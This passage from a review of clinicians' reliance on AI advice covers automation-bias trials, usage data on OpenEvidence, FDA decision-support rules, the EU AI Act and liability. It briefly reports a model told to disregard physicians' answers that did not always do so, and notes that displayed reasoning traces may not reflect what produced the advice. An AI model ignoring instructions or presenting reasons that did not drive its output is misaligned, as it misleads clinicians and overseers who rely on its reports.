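When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 percent). Physicians who did not see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40.4 percent). A study without this comparison might have attributed all 29 errors to over-reliance, when physicians would probably have made many of them anyway. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and after adjustment, the effect of seeing the suggestion could be anywhere from a 2.7-percentage-point reduction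 in these errors to a 36.8-point increase.

The published counts also allow a comparison with right suggestions, assuming that the suggestion was right in all the other consultations.

| AI's suggestion | Physician agreed, suggestion hidden | Physician agreed, suggestion visible | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 16 points |

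Seeing the suggestion increased agreement by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The assistant seems to have helped because it was right more often than wrong, not because its display helped physicians recognize its errors.

The benefit was concentrated in the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, while in the easiest cases it fell by 7.7 points. But the researchers called a case hard if physicians without the assistant had done badly on it, and each case had only about three such consultations. Some cases will have counted as hard because those few physicians were unlucky, and other physicians would have done better on them even without the assistant. The true difference in benefit between hard and easy cases is probably smaller.

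### Whether experience protects clinicians

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case described the findings in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk, which either matched or contradicted expert opinion. The residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

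| Residents | Right decision, correct estimate | Right decision, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (years 1–3) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the cancer cases, early-stage residents made the right decision 92 percent of the time when the AI estimated the risk correctly, but only 48 percent of the time when it underestimated the risk. Their median confidence in the estimates, on a five-point scale, fell from 4 when the estimates were right to 3 when they were wrong, which was not enough to protect their decisions. The advanced residents' median confidence fell from 5 to 1.

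*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, as its short title might run, gives a similar picture for brain scans.

 

Nine readers in that study looked for aneurysms with and without an AI system that sometimes marked harmless features. Of the scans where it did so, inexperienced readers called 63.3 percent unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3 percent unremarkable both with and without it.

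These results are more reassuring about experts than those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose very experienced readers lost nearly half their accuracy. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Those readers had to identify the findings on real mammograms themselves, while the breast-imaging residents read a written description of the findings. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were also usually far from the right ones, so anyone who knew what such findings normally mean could see the contradiction.

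Experience also protects clinicians against wrong advice mainly in their own field, so a hospital that relies on senior staff to catch errors would need to make sure that their experience is in the relevant field.

### A warning from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) also tested a way to help physicians catch wrong advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also received two cues when they opened a recommendation.

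One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, gives the rule for the colors:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy.
- Orange means that it is at or above that accuracy but below 100 percent.
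- Green means that it is 100 percent, and the display still includes a general caution.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging for such a small change to the screen, although the true benefit could be slight. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. In Lee and See's terms, the stated accuracy can correct a physician's average trust, but only the traffic light can improve the resolution of that trust, because it differs between cases.

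The traffic light's main advantage is that it is separate from ChatGPT's reasoning trace, so it can turn red even when the explanation is flawless. Like Goldman's second expert, the other models add evidence only if they are more likely to approve right advice than wrong advice.

Planted errors probably make this easier, because there is no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. Real errors may come from outdated text that all the models learned from, or from a detail that misleads them all.

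Suppose the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong advice and 10 percent of right advice. The following table shows what happens if wrong advice is rarer than in the trial, and then if the other models also make half of ChatGPT's errors and the light never turns red for those. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Wrong when light is red | Wrong when light is not red |
|---|---|---|
| Half of advice wrong, no shared errors | 89% | 18% |
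| One-tenth wrong, no shared errors | 47% | 2% |
| One-tenth wrong, half of errors shared | 31% | 7% |

A red light is much less reliable when errors are rare, and physicians may come to dismiss it, as they do with drug alerts. Shared errors are more dangerous because no red light appears when all the models make the same mistake, so the physician is wrongly reassured. In the last row, a physician who sees no red light is nearly three times as likely to have wrong advice as she would be if the models erred independently.

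Models can also make the same error because they were given the same information. If the three other models checked the verapamil recommendation using only the records that the agent had opened, they would all miss the weak ventricle. They might all approve the recommendation, and the light would be green. If each model could search the patient's record itself, it might find the ultrasound report.

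### Answering before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is for clinicians to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. They then have their own answer to defend, and a disagreement can alert them to a problem. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians diagnose cases from Goh and colleagues' trial with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. Some physicians saw its analysis first, while others gave their own answers first and could then revise them.

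In both orders, the system could also produce a table of the diagnoses that the physician and the AI had proposed. The table marked where they agreed and disagreed, and gave brief arguments for and against each diagnosis.

Physicians scored an average of 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 percent when they answered first, and 75 percent with ordinary resources. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

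Having physicians answer before they see the AI's advice may still be a good safeguard. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. If advice is more persuasive when it comes first, as the researchers suspect, it should also do more harm when it is wrong. A trial with planted errors could test this.

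Having physicians answer first did not prevent all harm either. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12. The gain over ordinary resources is also hard to interpret, because the 75 percent came from first answers that the same physicians later revised. Some physicians might have improved just by looking at the case again.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis then tended to resemble theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48 percent of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3 percent when the AI had. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers, but it did not always do so.

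A physician can avoid this by writing her answer where the AI cannot read it. If the AI then disagrees with her, she knows which choice to reconsider.

It is less clear whether the table of disagreements helped, because both groups had access to it. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, which suggests the new design made a difference. But far fewer of Everett and colleagues' participants were new to generative AI (8 percent, versus 32 percent in a survey of the earlier group). The system also failed to show the table in 10 percent of the cases where the physician answered first.

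### Making clinicians stop and check

Another approach is to interrupt clinicians before they accept the advice, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Medicine already uses some, such as checklists and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. The most effective interruptions were often the ones people found most frustrating.

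In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62.4 percent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations when they used it freely and 39.7 percent when they also had to reflect on its advice. They still often followed the right recommendations, so reflection didn't simply make them distrust all of its advice. But students in an experiment have time to reflect, and a clinician who has seen the same question many times that week may click through it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

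A specific question is probably better than a general one. "Are you sure?" would give the physician in the adenosine case nothing to look for, whereas "What would make verapamil dangerous for this patient, and have you ruled it out?" could prompt her to consider the ventricle within a few seconds. A hospital could reserve such questions for drugs that can kill, so that they stay rare enough for clinicians to read.

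According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has proposed other safeguards, including showing the probability of each AI result, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Qazi and colleagues' first trial suggests that teaching alone is not enough, since their physicians had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs. Accountability may make a physician more careful, but she still wouldn't have the ultrasound report.

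A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *From model failure to system harm* describes a strategy of this kind that reduced automation bias. The agent in the adenosine case could refuse to recommend verapamil until it had found an ultrasound report or the physician had entered one. The physician would miss some good advice, because most patients like hers have healthy ventricles, and someone would have to decide in advance which missing facts should stop a recommendation. But withholding the recommendation would keep it from misleading her, and the refusal would show her what to check.

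## Surveys, interviews and records of real clinical use

In most of the experiments, researchers showed clinicians an AI's answer and made sure they considered it. At work, clinicians decide for themselves whether to ask an AI, how much of the answer to read and whether to open a source. Surveys, interviews and usage records cover these choices but rarely show whether the advice was right.

### What physicians value in an AI's reasoning

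In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what makes physicians think that an LLM reasons well. Senior physicians wrote nine cases in fields such as cardiology and neurology. For each case, six LLMs and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field) questioned a simulated patient, asked for test results, and then gave a diagnosis and outlined treatment.

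Another 37 physicians read the nine analyses of each case they reviewed, including the exchanges with the patient. They ranked the analyses and scored each on seven qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest, just ahead of the senior specialists, and the doctors from other fields ranked lowest. The researchers estimated how strongly each score was associated with a better rank.

| Quality | Weight in the ranking |
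|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 |
| Logic of the questions to the patient | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 0.36 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | 0.33 |
| Completeness of the treatment | 0.26 |
| Completeness of the diagnosis | 0.23 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 0.18 |

The first row is less informative than it looks, because clinical acceptability was close to an overall judgement of the analysis and so was bound to be associated with a better rank. It covered whether the physician could act on the analysis in practice, how coherent the reasoning seemed and whether it took account of risks.

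The second row contrasts with what some physicians said in interviews. Several of the 11 interviewed put the diagnosis first, and one said that even the clearest line of questioning is no help if the diagnosis is wrong. In the rankings, however, the logic of the questions counted about as much as the accuracy of the diagnosis (the gap between 0.44 and 0.36 could be due to chance). Different physicians took part in the interviews and the rankings, but the contrast is still a reason not to design a trace purely from what physicians say they want.

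A model's questions show what it looked for, as the log of opened records did in the adenosine case. One physician objected that a model had proposed tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Another noticed that a model had recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient whose heart was too weak to cope with them, much like recommending verapamil for the man with the weak ventricle.

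But these physicians had the complete case and reference answers, and the emergency physician has neither. Knowing the right diagnosis may also have influenced how they judged the reasoning, since their scores for diagnosis and reasoning were closely correlated (0.76). The study therefore can't show whether physicians could use the reasoning to spot a wrong diagnosis. Despite its title, it also didn't measure trust or reliance directly, because nobody had to decide whether to follow a model's advice.

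Some physicians may care less about explanations than designers assume. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics. Only a few said it was important for physicians to understand how AI reaches its conclusions, while all seven said AI should not replace them as decision-makers. However, the interviews were about professional autonomy, so the physicians may have had little opportunity to bring up explanations.

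The seven also disagreed about what they would do if the AI contradicted them. One expected to feel uncertain, and another was sure that no AI system could match a physician's experience. These answers are weak evidence of what either would do when treating a patient. In the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed recommendations misled even physicians trained to judge AI output.

### What surveys add

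In surveys, many clinicians report using AI, but the figures are hard to compare because they cover different groups and different uses. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* cites a 2026 survey at one large academic center, where two-thirds of the hospitalists (doctors who look after hospital inpatients) who responded used AI in their clinical work. epocrates, which sells reference software to clinicians, reports that 44 percent of clinicians use AI for decision support, which is only one kind of clinical use. Clinicians who like AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it, which would inflate the figures.

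Tracking software records what doctors do, so it doesn't depend on their memory. The market research company ZoomRx tracked the online research of 137 US cancer and blood specialists for *From Search to Synthesis* (2026). The share who used AI rose from 17 to 46 percent in a year. Even if the 137 were a random sample, the 46 percent figure could be off by about 8 percentage points either way, and doctors who agree to tracking may not be typical.

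According to survey results from ZoomRx, physicians rate the output of medical AI platforms as less trustworthy than journals or established reference tools such as UpToDate. But when comparing treatments, they prefer AI platforms as often as the reference tools (29 percent each) and more often than journals.

This fits Lee and See's point that trust does not determine reliance. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of LLMs among clinicians to the ease of asking questions in plain text. A hospital that surveyed only its doctors' trust in AI could therefore conclude that they are cautious about it, even if they consult it every day.

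### How widely clinicians use cited answers

The largest usage dataset comes from OpenEvidence, a free American platform that answers clinicians' questions with citations to studies and guidelines. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA analysis of about 270 million queries from some 950,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* gives further figures.

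| | Early 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users per month | 355 | 703,265 |
| Queries per active user per month | 18 | 39.5 |
| Users who came back the next month | about 70% | 90% |

These figures are more precise than OpenEvidence's own claims. According to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, which quotes an NBC News report, the company says about 650,000 US doctors actively use the platform. The JAMA study counted only 556,200 physicians over two and a half years, although it may have left some accounts out. The study isn't fully independent either, because OpenEvidence supplied the data and three of its employees are co-authors.

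About half of the queries (51.9 percent) concerned clinical decisions. Physicians asked about treatment and management in 33.1 percent of their queries and about diagnosis in 13.9 percent. Most of the experiments with physicians tested diagnosis, so there is least evidence on reliance for treatment and management, which clinicians ask about most.

Many questions also came from people who were poorly equipped to judge the answer. About 70 percent of surgeons' queries were on nonsurgical topics, and 73 percent of anesthesiologists' queries were outside anesthesiology. Physicians within ten years of graduation submitted 61.8 percent of physicians' queries. In the breast-imaging experiments, wrong advice hurt the performance of inexperienced readers most.

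This pattern doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. A surgeon whose patient has diabetes has to look something up and might otherwise have relied on memory. TechTarget also reports that queries outside a physician's specialty were mostly about diseases and medications. Some of those queries have answers that are easy to confirm, such as a standard dose.

### When clinicians open the sources

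Query counts do not measure how often anyone opens a citation. Most of the doctors NBC News asked said they click through to the sources only when they get an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. However, Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* quotes an emergency physician who usually opens the papers.

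NBC spoke to just over two dozen people, including administrators and students, so "most" may mean about a dozen doctors. The doctors were also describing their own habits to a journalist, which gave them a reason to sound careful. Ding and colleagues recorded behavior in their experiment and found that laypeople hovered over a citation for only about one answer in ten.

Checking only surprising answers is a reasonable way to save time. If a physician already knows the usual treatment and the AI recommends the same one, both are probably right.

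However, the habit has two weaknesses. The first is that she won't check when she and the AI make the same mistake. Doctors often consult AI about something they already believe. In one of Mint's examples, a doctor used OpenEvidence to confirm that a spinal fracture called for a CT scan rather than an X-ray, and epocrates lists "reinforcing an existing line of reasoning" among the uses of AI. If the belief is wrong and the AI agrees, she will feel confirmed and won't open the cited sources.

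The other weakness of checking only surprising answers is that an answer can surprise a clinician only if she expected a different one. An emergency physician who asks about a rare tumor may have no expectation, so she would accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Clinicians with this habit therefore check least when they ask about something outside their own field, and many of the queries are of this kind.

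In the adenosine case, the recommendation would surprise the physician enough that she would open the guideline, but she would find nothing there about this patient's ventricle.

More precise links to sources could make checking quicker. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman designed a "click to inspect" display for AI summaries of medical records, which lets a clinician trace a single sentence of the summary to its source. They point out that when a citation links to a whole document, the clinician often has to search through long, fragmented notes. Two of the three work for the company Abstractive Health. Their design should help clinicians catch sentences that misreport the record, but not omissions, such as a heart ultrasound the summary never mentions, because there is no sentence to click.

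### A chatbot in crowded clinics

Unlike usage records, a randomized trial can show what would have happened without the AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist saw only age and sex.

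Consultations were shorter when patients had used PreA without help from staff (3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 without PreA). The specialists also rated its reports much more useful for coordinating care.

Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's suggestions. They tested whether a classifier could tell the clinical notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnoses and treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the AI's content.

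It is weaker than that, because a classifier detects systematic differences between two sets of notes, and advice can change decisions without producing such differences. Suppose the report changed the diagnosis for 1 patient in 20, and every changed note were easy to recognize. With equal numbers of notes in each set, even a perfect classifier would sort only 52.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent by chance. Real changes would be harder to detect, since a note with a wrong diagnosis reads much like any other note.

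Among patients who had used PreA, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with PreA's report in 66.7 percent of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7 percent. The specialist recorded no diagnosis in the remaining cases, more than a quarter of the total. When the specialist did record a diagnosis, it agreed with the report at least 92 percent of the time.

Such high agreement could mean that the specialists followed the chatbot or that they would have reached the same diagnoses anyway. Unlike the Spanish simulation by Cusacovich and colleagues, the PreA trial had no hidden suggestions that could help distinguish between these explanations.

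The specialists' answers make the result harder to interpret. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 called PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 picked its diagnostic suggestions as a valued feature. Either the suggestions changed some decisions and the classifier missed it, or most of the specialists valued suggestions that had no effect on their work, except perhaps as reassurance.

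A lack of influence would not necessarily be good either, since the specialists could have ignored correct suggestions. To judge the specialists' reliance, Tao and colleagues would have needed to know which suggestions were correct and what each specialist would have decided alone.

Specialists in the trial looked at each PreA report for an average of 15 seconds, long enough to read 60 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That is roughly the length of one short answer in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, but only about a third of a step-by-step explanation.

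Experiments with written cases usually leave out this pressure, so they may overstate how much clinicians check. A specialist who spends 15 seconds on a report would probably check less than the dermatologists in the CORA study, who had to judge every cited passage. She might also be less persuaded by reasoning she has no time to read. The PreA trial didn't test this because it didn't vary the amount of reasoning in the reports.

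### From a wrong answer to a patient

OpenEvidence makes serious mistakes. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of its answers about medications, which found errors including a dangerously high dose and misread research. When the tool misreads research it cites, the citation doesn't support the answer.

At this scale, even a very low error rate would produce many dangerous answers. In June 2026, users submitted about 28 million queries (703,265 × 39.5), roughly a third of them about treatment. If one treatment answer in 1,000 contained a dangerous error (a hypothetical rate), clinicians would receive about 9,000 such answers a month.

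Those numbers don't show how many patients were harmed. The clinician may recognize the dose as absurd, or a pharmacist may stop the order. If the drug reaches the patient and he gets worse, his illness may seem to explain it. To connect the harm to the answer, an investigator would need both the query and the patient's record, and different organizations usually hold the two. Some clinicians would also have made the same mistake without AI.

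The JAMA study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or their effect on patients, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the study. The editorial published with the study warns that the AI may misinterpret a source it cites or cite one that does not apply to the patient.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a blinded evaluation using 620 questions that physicians from 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence. Real questions are a better test than exam questions because they include the vague and awkward ones that clinicians ask at work.

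But a question can leave out the most important fact about the patient. Suppose the emergency physician types, "Which drug for supraventricular tachycardia in a stable patient with asthma?" An expert who sees only this question would rightly approve verapamil, although it could kill the patient, whose weak ventricle the question doesn't mention. Privacy rules can make such omissions more common. Mint reports that MaineHealth, a hospital system, advises its doctors not to enter protected health information into OpenEvidence.

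A hospital could get better evidence from its own system. For a random sample of cases, it could ask clinicians to record their plan before they see the advice, and have the software log which sources they open and what they then order. Specialists with the full record could later judge the plan and the advice without knowing which was which. The hospital could then calculate RAIR and RSR for real patients and check whether its clinicians open the sources more often when the advice is wrong. Recording a plan first might change how clinicians decide, so the hospital would also need to compare their final orders with those in similar cases outside the sample.

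## Legal requirements: the clinician's ability to review the basis of advice

In the United States, the government may leave an AI system unregulated partly because clinicians can check its advice themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device.

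### The four conditions in US law

To fall outside the definition, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analyzing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as ECG leads.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as guidelines.
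3. Its purpose is to support health care professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The legal conditions concern the software's intended purpose. A developer can meet them without evidence that clinicians actually review the basis of the advice or that the advice is usually right.

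In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised on January 29, 2026, the FDA (2026) explains how it interprets the conditions. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways. It is more lenient than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, the FDA now accepts a summary of the software's method if it is detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the advice.

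### The agent in the adenosine case

The agent that recommended verapamil would not qualify for the exemption, however good its reasoning trace was, because it reads the ECG itself. The FDA treats software that analyzes an ECG waveform to detect an abnormal rhythm as a device. If the agent had used only a clinician's written report of the tracing, that report would count as medical information.

The physician's lack of time is a second obstacle. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition on independent review, because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review. It adds that automation bias increases when urgent action is required.

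The agent also recommends only one drug. The FDA normally expects software to offer options, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It is unclear how strictly the agency would apply this, because one of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, and doctors often have several suitable ones to choose from.

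The FDA accepts prioritized lists of options, but these are not necessarily safer than a single recommendation. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated the AI's mistakes far more often when it gave a ranked list than when it gave a single diagnosis.

A less urgent version of the case would test the trace better. Suppose the man comes to a clinic a week later to discuss a drug that could prevent further attacks. The agent works only from written reports and again recommends verapamil, giving five reasoning steps and two citations.

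| What the FDA recommends showing | What the steps and citations provide |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, intended users and intended patients | Nothing |
| The inputs it requires, how to obtain them and how good they must be | The rhythm and the asthma, but no list of required inputs |
| Its general method or logic, in plain language | Medical reasons, which may not be what produced the advice |
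| The data it relies on, so that the clinician can judge whether they represent her patients | Two sources, but nothing about the data used to develop the system |
| The results of validation studies, including groups for which performance is untested or varies | Nothing |
| What is known and unknown about this patient, including missing data | The asthma, but not the missing heart ultrasound report |

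The developer can easily fill most of these gaps by putting everything except the last item in the product's labeling. But the physician may never read the labeling, and it is the same for every patient.

The last item belongs in the output and is the most likely to help her, because it would reveal that the ultrasound report is missing. In one of the FDA's examples, software for patients with kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The developer has to decide in advance what information the software should expect. An agent that answers any clinical question has no complete list of expected information, which was also the difficulty with applying VERDICT's method to emergencies.

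Citations alone would not satisfy the FDA. The agency gives the example of software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The clinician has enough time to review the advice and can see which patient information the software used, but the software still fails the condition on independent review because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or show other considerations, such as the warnings in the drugs' labeling.

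A link to an abstract is probably not enough by that standard. The warnings would be especially useful in the clinic, since verapamil's labeling states that the drug should be avoided in patients with severe left ventricular dysfunction. In a similar example that does qualify, the software summarizes the strength of each study, including the number of patients and the comparison group. Such a summary could show that the agent's review article was about laboratory volunteers who inhaled adenosine.

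The FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and a chain of thought seems well suited to this. But the agency's recommendations include no test of whether the displayed logic produced the advice. Reasons written after the software settled on a recommendation are arguably not its "basis". A clinician couldn't tell from the screen whether the displayed reasons produced the advice, and a developer might not know either.

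### What happens to software that is a device

If the agent is a device, the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective, which could include tests on patients with weak ventricles. But the agency has not yet decided how to evaluate generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The LLM tools that clinicians already consult have therefore not gone through this process.

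In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, on topics that include testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and agentic AI. Comments closed on October 19. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

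The paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but asks for refinements. The verapamil agent would rank high on consequences but fairly low on independence, because a physician has to order the drug. The low independence rank would be misleading if physicians usually accepted the agent's advice without checking it.

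### The EU AI Act

EU law has no comparable exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent body's assessment before sale. If software that needs this assessment uses AI, it also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. A deployer is the organization or person using the system under its own authority, so in a hospital these instructions may go to the administration and never reach the physician. They could still be valuable, because a hospital that learned that the agent was right for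 only 20 percent of patients with weak ventricles, as in the invented audit, could forbid its use for those patients.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

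Awareness may not be enough, since flawed recommendations misled even the trained physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. Article 14 would be stronger if regulators interpreted "effectively" as requiring developers to show that overseers catch errors.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, sets these dates:

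| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which requirements it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the separate uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |
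| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the 2028 date covers AI embedded in medical devices. The rules could still change before then, because Articles 13 and 14 are among those the Commission may limit. Machinery received a broader exemption. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, written before the final text, predicted that medical devices would remain subject to both the AI Act and EU device laws.

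The new duties will not apply to many older systems. A developer that has put a system on the market before August 2, 2028 can keep selling that system afterwards without following the high-risk rules, unless it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as a significant change, but the amendment leaves this unclear. The 2030 deadline could cover systems for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

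The amendment also weakened a training duty that already applies. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The World Health Organization raised a similar concern in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, warning that automation bias could lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed. The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, stated in 2023 that an LLM developed or adapted for medical purposes is likely to be a medical device, while a general-purpose model not marketed for medical use is unlikely to be one. Like the first three US conditions, this test depends on what the developer intends the model to do.

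### Whether clinicians who can review advice will do so

The US exemption makes most sense if clinicians who can review the basis of advice usually do. They have good reason to, because they will be accountable for the result. The rule may also improve products before anyone uses them, since a developer that has to describe its validation results has a reason to run validation studies.

Review can also happen after the physician's decision. A pharmacist could check the agent's log before dispensing the drug, or a hospital could examine several hundred logs and find that the agent often misses ultrasound reports. Neither check requires the physician to have read the trace. The hospital's audit would come too late for the patient with the weak ventricle, but it could protect later patients.

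The first objection to the assumption is that clinicians may lack the time to review the evidence. In its qualifying examples, the FDA assumes rather than shows that the professional has this time, saying she "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. The FDA makes an exception for critical, time-sensitive decisions, but ordinary clinics are also rushed. The specialists who used PreA looked at each report for an average of 15 seconds.

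Clinicians can also be misled when they do review the basis for advice. The dermatologists in the CORA study reviewed the basis for each recommendation, as lawmakers intended, but they often accepted wrong advice when its sources seemed to support it.

The idea that clinicians should not rely "primarily" on a recommendation has another problem. The same dermatologists would have been right more often if they had always followed CORA. If a system is considerably more accurate than its users, requiring them to put their own judgment first may increase under-reliance. The requirement is easier to defend when the system's accuracy is unknown, as it often is for software that no regulator has evaluated.

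The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the condition on independent review. Unlike a developer's stated intention, tests that included wrong recommendations and realistic time limits would show whether clinicians can use the displayed basis to reject bad advice.

### Who is liable

A clinician generally remains responsible for her treatment decision, whether she follows an AI's advice or overrides it. In a malpractice case, the main question is usually whether she did what a reasonably competent physician would have done. If she gave verapamil to the patient with the weak ventricle, and a competent physician would have looked for the ultrasound report, the agent's recommendation would probably not excuse her. The hospital might also be liable, either as her employer or for choosing or maintaining the system badly.

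A clinician who overrides the advice also takes a legal risk. If she gave adenosine to the patient with poorly controlled asthma and he stopped breathing, his lawyers could point out that step 3 of the trace contained a warning. The trace can also help her defense, for example by showing that the hospital's records contained no ultrasound report.

It is harder to predict when the vendor would be liable. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product subject to strict liability for defects. A vendor can also argue that the physician made an independent decision, and this argument is stronger the more of the basis for the advice she was shown. Displaying a reasoning trace could therefore shift some of the blame to the physician even if she had no time to read it.

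The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the developer was negligent. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law will continue to govern most claims against clinicians and hospitals.

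Courts have decided few cases about clinicians who followed or rejected an LLM's advice, and the standard of care may change as more physicians use these systems. A physician who ignores an AI today is unlikely to be negligent for that reason alone, but she could be if consulting one became normal practice and she missed something it would probably have caught.
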